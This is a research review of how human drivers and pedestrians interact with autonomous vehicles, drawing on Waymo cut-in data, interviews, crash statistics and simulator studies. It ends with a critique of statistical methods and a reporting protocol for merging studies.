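*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines human drivers who changed lanes into the space ahead of a Waymo car. In these merges the AV has to make room for the human driver, but the merges that matter most for judging how considerately an AV drives are those in which the AV moves in.

Waymo publishes 9.1-second recordings of its cars and the traffic around them. Alhuraish and colleagues used 25,906 recordings in which the Waymo car stayed at or above 5 metres per second for five seconds. Their program detected 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars and 3,172 ahead of nearby human-driven cars. For each cut-in, they measured the gap at the moment of entry between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the car behind.

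| | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap from 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The median gap was two metres shorter ahead of a Waymo car, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the two groups overlap heavily, so if we picked one cut-in from each at random, the gap ahead of the Waymo car would be smaller about 57% of the time.

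Gaps under 5 metres and gaps over 10 metres were both rarer ahead of Waymo cars than ahead of human-driven cars. Some of this difference could come from sensor error. A Waymo car's data gives its own position accurately, but the positions of other cars have to be estimated, so a gap between two human-driven cars depends on two estimates instead of one. The extra error would spread those gaps out in both directions, but it wouldn't obviously shift the median by two metres.

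The number of cut-ins doesn't show whether drivers cut in on AVs more or less often than on human-driven cars, because each recording comes from one Waymo car, often with many human-driven cars around it.

### Oddities in the cut-in data

Time-to-collision was undefined in 91.4% of cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars because the two cars were not getting closer. The car cutting in was usually faster and pulling away. Alhuraish and colleagues nevertheless describe the larger speed difference in these cut-ins as a higher "closing speed", and take it as a sign that drivers expected the AV to accommodate them.

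A driver who is pulling away can safely take a smaller gap. Based on the medians, the gap ahead of a Waymo car would grow by about 1.9 metres a second, and the gap ahead of a human-driven car by about 1.1 metres. After two seconds at steady speeds, the two gaps would be nearly equal, at 11.4 and 11.7 metres. This calculation is rough, because medians of different measures don't describe any single cut-in, but speed could account for much of the difference in gaps.

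The researchers repeated the comparison using only cut-ins where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gap was still shorter ahead of Waymo cars, at 7.51 metres against 9.25. This check made the cars behind more alike in speed but didn't match how much faster the other car was going, so a fairer test would match both.

Two other figures point to measurement errors. The median "minimum distance" during the lane change was 12.10 metres ahead of Waymo cars, well above the median gap at entry. The minimum covers the whole manoeuvre, including the moment of entry, so its median cannot be larger if both distances are measured from bumper to bumper, as the paper defines them. The figures for human-driven cars have the same problem. The excess is roughly a car's length, so one of the distances may have been measured between the cars' centres.

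The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds in both groups. The program ignored anything under 0.5 seconds, and the recordings have ten frames per second, so at least half of the lane changes were within one frame of that minimum. The one cut-in that the paper replays in detail took 2.5 seconds. Perhaps the program timed only the last part of each lane change. It may also have counted other movements as lane changes, since on a bend a car that stays in its lane can seem to drift sideways relative to the AV. Researchers could find out by checking a random sample of the events by eye.

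The replayed cut-in is also atypical, although the paper calls it representative. The AV was closing on the other car at 3 metres per second at entry, which was true of fewer than one in ten cut-ins.

### Exploitation or justified confidence

If the shorter gaps are real and speed doesn't explain them, there are two possible explanations, which Alhuraish and colleagues accept could both be true. Drivers may be exploiting the AV by taking a gap they know is tight because they expect it to brake. Or they may have learned, perhaps without noticing, that the AV brakes smoothly and reliably, so a smaller gap seems safe enough.

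A recording can't show whether a driver was exploiting the AV or was simply confident, because the gap, the speeds and the AV's braking can be the same in both cases. A driver exploiting the AV would admit that the gap was too small to take in front of a human driver, while a confident driver would see nothing unusual about it.

The shortage of gaps under 5 metres also doesn't show whether drivers exploit the AV. It seems to count against exploitation, since a driver who is sure the AV will give way could enter a small gap. But Alhuraish and colleagues note that the AV tends to leave more room ahead of itself, so drivers may rarely need small gaps. They advise AV designers to add at least two metres of buffer, although a longer buffer could invite more cut-ins.

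A study could record local drivers' lane changes with a camera in their own cars, show them a few clips the same evening, and ask whether they would have taken that gap in front of a human driver and what they expected the car behind to do. This would be better than only asking how safe they felt, because a driver exploiting an automated vehicle may feel perfectly safe. The clips should include cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars at similar relative speeds. Checking whether drivers' confidence is accurate would also require comparing their feelings with the actual risk.

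### What people who share roads with AVs report

Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people in US cities where driverless cars operate. A recruitment agency found most of them, and nine came through a Reddit forum about self-driving cars or its members. Of the 34 who said how often they encountered AVs while driving, 27 encountered them at least once a week. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and counted how many people mentioned each.

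| What people described | People, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| AVs getting stuck or blocking traffic | 27 |
| Feeling unsafe, or less safe than around human drivers | 25 |
| Feeling safe, or safer than around human drivers | 20 |
| Being more cautious around AVs | 19 |
| Not knowing what an AV would do next | 18 |
| More frustration or anger | 17 |
| Less frustration or anger | 10 |
| Taking advantage of AVs | 10 |

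The same driving habits pleased some people and annoyed others. Thirty-two people described the automated vehicles' driving as cautious and rule-abiding, which many saw as a safety benefit, but one driver was "very much annoyed" at being stuck behind such a slow car. Some said they got less angry with an automated vehicle than with a human driver because there was nobody in it to be angry at.

Some interviewees cut AVs off on purpose. One, who had ridden in AVs many times and was sure from experience that they stop for people, said, "I can definitely merge in front of that robot car", because it would stop. This driver was both confident in the AV and exploiting it, so researchers shouldn't make people choose between confidence and exploitation when explaining why they merge in front of AVs.

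The wider results are consistent with this. People who trusted AVs, or found them reliable, were more likely to describe taking advantage of them. But Nordhoff and colleagues sorted the interviews into about 80 themes, which gives more than 3,000 possible pairs. Without a correction for so many tests, over 150 pairs could look related by chance. These associations are worth testing in a new study, but they are weak evidence until then.

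The counts aren't equivalent to survey percentages, because someone who didn't mention being cautious may still have been cautious. The interviewers asked everyone to think of an encounter that felt unsafe, which probably brought some to mind, but 22 people said they had never had one. The sample was highly educated, and the researchers couldn't check people's memories against what had happened.

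The table's biggest drawback for judging an AV's effect on other drivers is that it mixes drivers with pedestrians and cyclists. Many of the quoted fears come from pedestrians who worried that the car hadn't seen them. Some accounts don't concern driverless cars. One person described being rear-ended on a freeway by a Tesla whose driver was asleep, but Tesla's system was only partially automated and needed human supervision. Nordhoff and colleagues recommend comparing the groups in future work, and separate counts for drivers would be a good start.

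### Stopping at the wrong moment

Interviewees mentioned getting stuck more than any other AV behaviour, and video shows how it happens. For *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts riding in self-driving cars. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), the main problem they found was that the cars struggled to tell when to go and when to give way.

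In one video, a family of four is waiting at a kerb with no crossing. An automated car slows down, and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. Nobody is hurt, so the encounter would be a success if measured by collisions. The waiting time wouldn't show the worst part, which was that the car moved just after the family had concluded it wouldn't.

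Drivers have a similar problem at American four-way intersections, where they have to work out who arrived first. Brown, who has also filmed AVs there, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that they stop and then take a very long time to decide. They sometimes start at the same moment as another car and then stop again, which leaves the other driver unsure whether the AV is going. The always-yield AV in the New York experiment caused the same kind of hesitation, which suggests that the experiment captured a problem real drivers face.

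Brown wrote in The Conversation that the AVs in the recordings most often responded to unusual situations by simply stopping. Engineers call the state an AV falls back to a "minimal risk condition", but a car that stops in a live lane shifts some of the risk and most of the work to the people behind it. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that AVs in cities need to interact with the people around them rather than rely only on passive fallbacks.

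Hannah Pelikan, who films self-driving shuttle buses for the same project as Brown, suggests that when people make space for an AV, it should detect this and move quickly. Researchers could measure this by timing how long an AV takes to move after another driver has clearly given way, and counting how often it starts and stops again. Two people should code each clip separately, since "clearly given way" is a judgement.

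Online videos can't show how common these failures are, because people are more likely to upload a ride in which something went wrong. The camera is also usually inside the AV, so we see the other driver only from a distance and never hear what they thought. The YouTube footage dates from 2023 or earlier, and the software has changed since then, although Brown was still describing hesitation at intersections in 2026.

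In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 pedestrians spend 20 minutes repeatedly crossing a public road used by commercial robotaxis, while a drone recorded everyone's movements. The pedestrians rated their trust in AVs before and after. The paper reports a significant rise in trust, but in its final model the overall change was not significant (p = 0.2) and depended on how receptive each person was to AVs. Studies of drivers could copy this design by having people repeatedly merge on a road that AVs use and rate each encounter with an AV or a human driver. They should also keep a question on workload. Chang and colleagues left out their one item on mental effort to match earlier studies.

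### Crash records

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower. These figures include all such crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found that driverless Waymo cars crashed less often than human drivers, by 68% from 2021 to 2024. AV companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, which human drivers often don't report, so the researchers read each crash description and counted only crashes where they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million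 miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Automated vehicles can have a low crash rate and still frustrate other drivers. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a Waymo car is involved in one about every 1.5 million miles. Someone could meet a Waymo car every morning for years without seeing a crash, yet have to brake for one every week. Crash records would not include that braking, and frustration among other drivers, even if common, would not be evidence that the cars are dangerous.

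Rear-end crashes come closest to connecting crash data with human-robot interaction, because they involve a driver reacting to the car ahead. In Waymo's figures, rear-end crashes with injuries were 48% below the number expected from human drivers, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

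The reduction is probably smaller because an AV has less control over the driver behind it. Unnecessary stops may also have surprised some of those drivers, though the totals don't show how many. A Waymo car is still less likely than a human-driven one to be hit from behind, so any harm from unexpected stops hasn't outweighed its other advantages.

The record also leaves out some crashes that matter to other drivers, because Waymo counts only those in which something touched its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in which one vehicle rear-ended another that was two places behind a Waymo car. Excluding such cases is fair for comparing crash rates, because police data for human drivers don't count untouched vehicles either, but the result doesn't fully measure how the AV affects traffic. The human benchmarks also exclude freeways, so they are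 of little use for judging how well AVs merge from a ramp at speed.

### What regulators and companies count

Official reporting in the United States also centres on crashes. As Teoh and colleagues explain, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required AV companies since 2021 to report crashes that cause, or may have caused, death, injury or property damage. At first, the requirement covered any physical contact. Since June 2025, the thresholds have been closer to those for police reports, so the data are easier to compare with those for human drivers but include fewer minor incidents.

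Responding to the Insurance Institute's findings, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said people should judge AVs on data from millions of miles rather than on a "perception of a lack of safety that isn't supported by data", in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Such data is good for estimating how often AVs crash, but a study of whether other drivers feel safe has to measure their perceptions.

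The main outcomes on Waymo's safety page are injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments. None of them measures how other drivers felt or how hard they had to work. Waymo separately assesses whether its cars are ready for the road, using methods described in its Safety Case, so the page alone doesn't show whether that assessment considers other drivers' experience.

Waymo could add a useful measure by publishing how often drivers brake hard behind or beside its cars, along with the same figure for human-driven cars in the same traffic. This would require no surveys, because its cars already track the vehicles around them. Alhuraish and colleagues needed that tracking to study cut-ins.

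## Errors in combining ratings with merging outcomes

Researchers who record both how people felt and what they did must combine the two, and the results don't always agree. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of data from pedestrians at a crosswalk on a Spanish university campus. Thirty-two people crossed in front of a real automated car approaching at 30 km/h. The car braked either gently from 40 metres or twice as hard from 20 metres. A light strip on its bumper either stayed off or turned from red to green as the car braked.

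After each crossing, people rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that the car would stop. The researchers also recorded how far away the car was when each person stepped into its lane. The averages below come from the paper's counts of each answer.

| Braking | Light | Average confidence | When people stepped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | On | 6.16 | Earliest |
| Gentle | Off | 5.25 | Second |
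| Hard | On | 5.31 | Later |
| Hard | Off | 4.69 | Later |

People were most confident and stepped into the road earliest with gentle braking and the light, but the two measures differed in other comparisons. With hard braking, the light raised confidence but did not lead people to step out earlier. Without the light, people stepped out earlier with gentle braking than with hard braking, but the rise in confidence was not statistically significant.

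Izquierdo and colleagues suggest that the car's motion mattered more than the light when people decided whether to cross. That is plausible, but people gave their ratings after the car had stopped for them, which may have made them remember being more confident than they were.

### Treating feeling safe as being safe

Perceived and actual safety often go together. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Approach Pedestrians?*, Bopp-Bertenbreiter, Pottin and Wagner-Hartl (2022) showed 36 people videos of cars approaching pedestrians. Participants felt less safe when the car braked late and left a smaller time margin.

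Averages can still hide the merges in which the two come apart. Suppose drivers complete 100 merges with AV A and 100 with AV B, and researchers sort each merge by how safe the driver felt and how risky it was. These counts are invented:

| | Low actual risk | High actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Driver felt safe | Warranted confidence: A 70, B 78 | Unwarranted confidence: A 2, B 8 |
| Driver felt unsafe | Unnecessary alarm: A 20, B 12 | Warranted alarm: A 8, B 2 |

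AVs A and B each produced ten risky merges, but drivers noticed eight of A's and only two of B's. The totals alone don't show this difference. They make B look as safe as A in practice and better on perceived safety, since drivers felt safe in 86 merges with B and 72 with A.

Unwarranted confidence is the most dangerous of the four results because a driver who wrongly feels safe sees no reason to brake or leave more room. Unnecessary alarm also causes problems, such as stress and needless hard braking.

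In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) deliberately gave participants unwarranted confidence in an automated car. In their pedestrian simulator, the car showed a band of light when it was giving way. With the light on, people trusted the car more, rated crossing as less risky and stepped out earlier. After 36 trials, the light came on but the car kept going at 48 km/h, and 19 of the 53 participants were on the road when it passed.

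Their confidence was reasonable, since the consent form had told them that the light meant the car was yielding. Afterwards, people rated the risk of the failed trials at around 8 out of 10 on average. A researcher who saw only those ratings might have concluded that people judged the danger well.

To check for unwarranted confidence, researchers need a rating and a measure of risk from the same merge. They should calculate the risk just before the driver responds, for example from the braking required at that moment. If they use the final gap instead, they will classify a frightened driver who brakes in time under "unnecessary alarm", even though the alarm made the merge safe.

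### Mishandling who went first

Suppose drivers rate a merge 4 out of 5 when they go first and 2.5 when the AV does, whichever AV they meet. AV A goes first in 30% of merges and AV B in 60%:

average for A = 0.70 × 4 + 0.30 × 2.5 = 3.55

average for B = 0.40 × 4 + 0.60 × 2.5 = 3.10

An engineer who saw only the averages might try to make B's movements smoother. But drivers rate the two AVs identically when they go first, and identically when they don't. The order is a mediator, meaning that the AV's behaviour affects it and it then affects the rating. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a formula for this kind of effect, which multiplies the change in how often the AV goes first by the change in rating when it does:

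effect through order = (0.60 − 0.30) × (2.5 − 4) = −0.45

That is the whole difference between the averages.

Whether to adjust for merging order depends on the question. To learn how an AV affects drivers overall, researchers should not adjust, because going first more often is part of how B drives. To learn whether drivers dislike something else about B, such as its braking or the gaps it leaves, they need to compare merges with the same order. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls the effect measured this way a controlled direct effect, and warns that the comparison can fail if something unmeasured influences both the mediator (here, merging order) and the outcome (the driver's rating).

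A driver's temperament could do this. Suppose 50 of 100 drivers are nervous and rate every merge 2.5, while the other 50 are relaxed and rate every merge 4. Both AVs then average 3.25. AV A goes ahead of the nervous drivers only, so the merges in which it goes first average 2.5. AV B goes ahead of all the nervous drivers and half of the relaxed ones:

average when B goes first = (50 × 2.5 + 25 × 4) / 75 = 3.0

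After adjustment, the pushier AV looks half a point better in the merges where it goes first, even though every driver rated the two AVs the same. Randomly assigning drivers to AVs doesn't prevent this bias. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) describes the same bias in randomised medical trials.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring nervousness before the experiment and including it in the analysis. They can also choose starting positions that nearly determine the merging order, as several did in the coupled simulator, but the result then applies only to merges with little to negotiate.

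Merging order doesn't fully explain the ratings, though, because drivers in the New York experiment were more relaxed with the responsive AV than with one that let them go first more often.

### Discarding merges that ended in a collision

Excluding collisions from the ratings can make the more dangerous AV look better. Suppose two AVs each take part in 100 merges, and drivers rate the 90 smooth ones 4. In the other ten merges with AV A, drivers avoid a crash and give a rating of 2. With AV B, eight of the other ten end in a crash, which drivers would rate 1, and the remaining two get a 2.

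| | AV A | AV B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all merges | 3.80 | 3.72 |
| Average without collisions | 3.80 | 3.96 |

AV B gains because its worst merges have disappeared from the data, while A's remain.

At Delft, Scarì and colleagues excluded 11 of 400 merges with the AV and 3 of 200 between people. Excluding 2.75% of merges can shift an average rating by at most 2.75% of the scale's length, so the exclusions probably had little effect. Any effect most likely made the AV look slightly better.

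Medical researchers have a similar problem, called truncation by death, because they can measure quality of life only in patients who survive. *A First Course in Causal Inference* includes a trial of ventilation for patients with lung injury. Of those given smaller breaths, 75% survived, compared with 65% of those given breaths of the usual size. But only 17% of the survivors given smaller breaths could breathe unaided by day 28, compared with 21% of the other survivors.

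The smaller breaths may have saved weaker patients, who then lowered the average. The textbook calculates that the treatment could have reduced unaided breathing by 2 to 18 percentage points among patients who would have survived either way. With sampling error included, there may have been no reduction.

Another option is to give everyone who dies the worst possible score. Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *Matching methods for truncation by death problems*, point out that this estimates a well-defined effect but mixes the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on the outcome. Giving every collision a rating of 1 has the same drawback, since a lower average could mean more collisions or less pleasant merges.

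After a simulator crash, researchers can ask drivers how safe they felt just before impact. If drivers report perceived safety continuously, the lowest rating up to the merge or collision is available for every trial. The rating at the moment a car crosses the lane marking is missing from trials in which the cars collide first.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to exclude data. Kaleefathullah and colleagues removed 7 of their 60 participants for repeatedly walking out in front of cars that were not stopping, which they considered unrealistic. One of the seven did this in 17 of 18 trials. They also published the results for all 60 participants, which were generally the same.

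### Reading "not significant" as "no difference"

A difference in ratings is much easier to detect than a difference in collisions, because every merge produces a rating and only a few produce a collision. A paper that reports a significant difference in ratings but not in collisions may therefore be wrong to conclude that the ratings revealed a problem that the collision data did not.

Suppose an AV really raises the collision rate from 1% to 3% and lowers the average rating by 0.3 points, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With 200 independent merges in each condition, the experiment has about an 85% chance of detecting the difference in ratings but only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference in collisions. If the two tests are also independent of each other, the chance that only the ratings differ significantly is 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%.

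So the most likely result is the one that seems to show that ratings are valuable, even though this AV has tripled the collision rate. Ratings may still contain information that collisions don't, but this pattern of p-values can't prove it.

The crosswalk study shows that the same mistake is possible with a single measure. Without the light, average confidence was 0.56 points higher with gentle braking than with hard braking, but this difference was not significant. With hard braking, the light raised average confidence by 0.62 points, which was significant. The two differences are nearly identical, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the light affects confidence and gentle braking doesn't. The evidence for a conflict between confidence and crossing behaviour without the light is therefore weak.

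The conflict with hard braking is more convincing. The light did not significantly affect the car's distance or speed when people stepped out, and the time-to-collision was significantly shorter with the light.

To show that two collision rates are about the same, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, then look for evidence against differences at least that large in both directions, rather than evidence against no difference, as in an ordinary test. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a tutorial on the method, recommends using two one-sided tests. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the chosen limits.

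Suppose 4 of 400 merges end in a collision with the AV and 4 of 400 with a human driver, and researchers decide that a difference of one percentage point would matter. The observed difference is zero, but the approximate 90% interval is:

0 ± 1.645 × √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 400) = ± 1.2 percentage points

Even with identical results, the researchers can't conclude that the rates are equivalent. If both true rates were 1%, they would need roughly 1,700 merges per condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. By the same method, the Delft collision counts can't rule out an increase of about three percentage points with the AV.

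For collisions, a one-sided version usually makes more sense because fewer crashes aren't a concern. It tests only whether the AV is worse by more than the chosen limit. Even a limit of one extra crash in every hundred merges would be intolerable on a real road, but a simulator experiment of this size can show only that an AV isn't dramatically worse.

### Hiding the trade-offs in one score

Developers often want a single number for each controller, but the ranking can depend on how they calculate that number. In this invented example, drivers feel safer with controller A, while controller B more often completes its merge before the lane ends. Scores range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

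| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Merges completed | 90% | 98% |
| Score with equal weights | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score with 20% of the weight on perceived safety | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Score with equal weights, counting 90% completed as 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A scores higher with equal weights, and B scores higher if completing merges gets most of the weight. B also scores higher, even with equal weights, if the developer treats 90% as the bottom of the scale for completed merges. Changing the scale this way has the same effect as changing the weights.

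Researchers can also say that a score covers people's feelings without measuring those feelings. *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (2019) calculates a robot's safety score from its distance and relative speed. The paper describes this as covering psychological safety, because a robot that rushes towards someone is threatening even if it doesn't hit them. That is a reasonable guess, but researchers would have to ask people how they feel to find out whether the score matches.

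There are three main alternatives to a single score:

- **Separate reporting** gives every measure its own result. It hides nothing, but leaves readers to decide which controller is better.
- **Minimum thresholds** reject any controller that falls short on any measure. If the minimums are 3.5 for perceived safety and 95% for completed merges, both controllers fail. This prevents comfort from compensating for crashes, but treats 3.49 and 3.51 as very different.
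- **Pareto comparison** prefers one controller only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Neither A nor B beats the other, but a controller with scores of 4.3 and 98% would beat both. With many measures, there may be no clear winner.

The best first step is to set safety thresholds. A controller that crashes too often should fail, however pleasant its other merges are. Researchers can then compare the remaining controllers on each measure separately.

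Combining measures can still be useful. A developer choosing among hundreds of settings has to rank them, and explicit weights are easier to criticise than a private judgement. If researchers fix the formula in advance, they need only one statistical test and can't pick whichever measure favours their controller. Averaging works particularly well for several questions about the same feeling, because random errors in the answers partly cancel out.

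Anyone who publishes a combined score should also publish its component scores and show how much the weights can change before the ranking changes. With the first scaling in the example, A ranks first whenever perceived safety carries more than about 29% of the weight.

### Repeated drivers, many tests and uneven scales

Twenty drivers who each rate 20 merges produce 400 ratings, but not 400 independent opinions. A mixed-effects model accounts for this by estimating what the ratings have in common and how drivers differ:

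rating = overall average + average effect of the AV + this driver's usual level + this driver's own response to the AV + remaining variation

The fourth term is easy to leave out, but it matters. Suppose each driver rates ten merges with an AV and ten with a human driver, and the AV lowers ratings by 0.3 points on average. The effect varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.8. If the standard deviation of all the ratings together is about 1, the three analyses give:

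| Analysis | Standard error | Effect divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 400 ratings as independent | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Allow for each driver's usual level | 0.09 | 3.5 |
| Also allow for each driver's response to the AV | 0.16 | 1.9 |

The effect is clearly significant in the first two analyses. The third is the right one for drawing conclusions about drivers in general, and its p-value is about 0.07. Allowing only for each driver's usual level makes the result look even more certain than ignoring the drivers.

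*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) used a model of the second kind. Its 24 participants supervised a partly automated car in a simulator. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist unless they intervened. Their ratings after each drive included how much control they had felt and how well the car had understood them.

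The more the driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt understood (p = 0.001). George and colleagues had also expected people who reacted slowly to feel less in control, but slow reactors felt more in control (p = 0.01). If this effect is real, it is another example of unwarranted confidence, this time by the driver of the automated car.

However, they had 15 hypotheses linking a measure of driving to a rating. The Bonferroni correction, which Izquierdo and colleagues used, multiplies each p-value by the number of hypotheses. Multiplying by 15 leaves the first result significant at 0.015, but the surprising one rises to 0.15 and is no longer significant. George and colleagues sensibly separated their hypotheses from exploratory tests, which they did not correct and presented only as ideas for future experiments.

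A merging study that tests four measures separately for highway and ramp drivers already has eight tests. If the AV has no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by choosing one primary outcome for drivers' experience and one for safety before they collect data, and correcting the remaining tests for multiple comparisons.

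Averaging ratings also assumes that the steps between them are equal, an objection Bolton and colleagues raised about NASA-TLX. An ordinal mixed-effects model avoids this assumption by using only the order of the ratings. It estimates how the AV changes the odds of a rating above each point on the scale, while still accounting for repeated ratings from the same driver.

Researchers should also show how many drivers gave each rating. If every driver rates one AV 3, while half rate another 1 and half rate it 5, both AVs average 3, even though the second made half the drivers feel unsafe. A model that estimates only a general shift up or down in ratings could also miss this difference.

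### Tuning a controller to the ratings

Sadigh's controller had no term for how the other driver feels. Adding ratings to its reward would address this, but the controller may then get good ratings without merging better. It could let every car go first and delay the traffic behind it. If researchers record safety ratings only at the lane marking, it could also frighten drivers earlier and still get good ratings because they had time to recover.

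Rewarding a controller for trust could become dangerous. The light in the pedestrian simulator raised trust, so such a controller might learn to switch it on as often as possible, including when the car was not going to stop.

Chance is a problem even if the controller finds no loopholes. Suppose a developer tests 50 settings that drivers like equally, with a true average rating of 3.5, and each setting's measured average has a standard error of 0.3. The highest measured average will typically be about 4.2, so the developer will overestimate that setting by about 0.7 points. New drivers will probably rate it about 3.5.

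Training on a calculated score instead of ratings takes fewer resources but adds another source of error. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find dangerous scenes in recorded traffic. Its training signal combined a formula for the risk a driver perceives with one for physical risk.

On one dataset, the network's score for separating hazardous scenes from others was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes the network useful for finding scenes to test, but it doesn't show that the formula matches drivers' feelings. A controller trained to minimise the formula's output would learn any mistakes in the formula.

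Developers can still use ratings to tune a controller, but they should set firm limits on collisions and margins so that a good rating can't make up for a risky merge. They should then test the chosen version with new drivers and include measures not used in the tuning, such as workload and the other car's braking. They should also check whether drivers still notice risky merges, since the tuning may have made drivers less alarmed by merges that are still dangerous.

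### A reporting protocol for a merging study

1. Before collecting data, publish the primary outcomes, the smallest differences that would matter, the rules for excluding data and the formula for any combined score.
2. Describe the starting positions and speeds, and include merges between two human drivers from the same starts.
3. State what drivers knew about the AV, and whether anyone had tuned it using the study's measures.
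4. For every merge, including collisions, record who went first, the safety margins, each car's braking and delay, and each driver's rating.
5. Report the numbers of drivers, pairs and merges in each condition, and count each merge once.
6. List every excluded merge by condition, with the reason, and give the main results with and without the exclusions.
7. Give the average rating over all merges first, then separate averages for merges in which the driver went first and those in which the other car did.
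8. Show how often drivers felt safe in risky merges and unsafe in low-risk ones, using the risk just before they responded.
9. Give a confidence interval for every difference, and claim that collision rates are similar only if an equivalence or one-sided test supports it.
10. Use a model that allows for each driver's usual rating and own response to the AV, and label exploratory tests.
11. Publish the data for each merge, with drivers' identities removed, so that other researchers can try different thresholds and weights.
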